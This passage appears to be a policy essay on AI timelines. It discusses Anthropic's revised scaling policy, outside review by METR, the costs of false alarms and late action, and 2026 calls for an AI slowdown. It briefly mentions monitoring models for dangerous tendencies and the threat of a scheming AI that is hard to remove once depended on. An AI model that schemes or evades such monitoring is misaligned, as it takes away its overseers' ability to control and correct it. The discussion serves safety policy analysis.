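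Crossing that threshold also changes less than one might expect. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models for dangerous tendencies, fund ambitious security research, and publish reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, saying that every developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state that stole the model nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit unilaterally to meeting that standard.

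According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company promised in an earlier, stricter version of the policy to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and an executive told *TIME* that one-sided commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

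Critics considered this a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how far Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on the old commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself.

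A trigger gives weak warning if the company that set it can rewrite it when it gets close. Anthropic's trigger was still useful. Because Anthropic had written down a number, METR could check it, Cotra could dispute it, and the company had to tell investors how near it was. A better trigger would apply once crossing is plausible, since waiting for a best estimate above 2 means acting late about half the time. Anthropic suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less.

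People outside the company also need to be able to check its conclusions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method. For the study of AI research, METR saw far more data and could list which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can make narrow redactions. This is an improvement, but the company still decides who gets access and can still remove evidence that others would need to check the conclusions.

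### False alarms and late action

If acting too late is ten times as bad as acting unnecessarily, people should act whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%, which is close to Hobbhahn's 10%. But about ten in eleven alarms raised at that probability would be false, and people stop listening after several false alarms.

Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027* and newspapers reported the year as a firm prediction. He notes that academics may mean a median when they name a year, while most listeners think they can complain if nothing has happened by then. In the discussion of his essay, a reader said the scenario should have used a later year. One of the scenario's writers replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began, and that moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work.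 Another participant thought it prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040, which would still be true after an uneventful 2027.

People also lose years of useful work to false alarms. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he later put off another book for the same reason. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A student who quits a doctorate because of one alarming forecast may not be able to go back when the forecast changes.

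Hasty policy has more time to do damage if transformative AI takes longer to arrive. The White House considered the chance that export controls would speed up China's own chip industry, but according to Ord it was concentrating on short timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had thirteen years to catch up. The controls might still have been right, since they may matter a great deal if AI comes early, but their value depends partly on when it comes.

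Acting too late is worse than acting too early in the cases that matter most, because no one can recover a stolen model, and a scheming AI is hard to remove from a company that already depends on it. Governments are also slow to start, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, while AI improves quickly. He writes that in four years AI went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies.

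Different measures call for different levels of alarm because the consequences of being wrong vary so much between them. Secure computers, outside inspection and a written emergency plan are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, so a 10% chance of early arrival easily justifies them. Expensive or hard-to-reverse measures, such as stopping the training of new models for years, require either a higher probability of early arrival or a much stronger case that the danger is extreme.

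### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for a global slowdown in AI development. The essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei wanted independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*. His first concern, Brinsa notes, was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that the heads of two competing companies supported the call.

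Agreement among competitors has some value, but none of them has to act on it until the others do. Anthropic says in its policy that it won't stop alone. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported that the head of Google DeepMind had similar doubts about slowing down without regulation.

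This objection is strong against a long pause by one company and much weaker against a law or treaty that binds all companies. It also suits companies that would rather not stop, and they could use it to excuse almost anything. How much a company would lose by pausing alone depends on its lead. A company six months ahead could use some of that time for safety work and still be first, while one with no lead would fall behind at once.

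The AI Futures Project has proposed a way to bind everyone, called Plan A (unrelated to the invented plan above). *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal that depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. In its scenario, the US government realises in the late 2020s that it cannot control the approach to an intelligence explosion while the race continues, which gives it a reason to make an agreement. The two rival governments would have to trust or verify each other's restraint, which would be difficult, and on Yudkowsky's argument, they may not agree that the time to act has come.

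Others would go further. Mowshowitz thinks time is running out and that the companies could choose to stop or be stopped by others, though he acknowledges that the estimates of acceleration may be wrong. A reader of Ord's essay argued that people should shift some effort from making AI safe to delaying it, because safety research is least likely to succeed in time if AI comes early. That is reasonable if delay is achievable, but otherwise the effort would have done more good in safety research.

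People who doubt short timelines have the most reason to object to a slowdown, since it would delay useful AI to protect against something they don't expect. They would lose less from preparations for a slowdown than from the slowdown itself. Governments could agree now on how to inspect data centres and on what evidence would justify a limit, without imposing one.

If an international limit did slow AI development, a year of modest progress would be very weak evidence of how difficult transformative AI is to build. People who took it as reassurance might lift the limit for the wrong reason.
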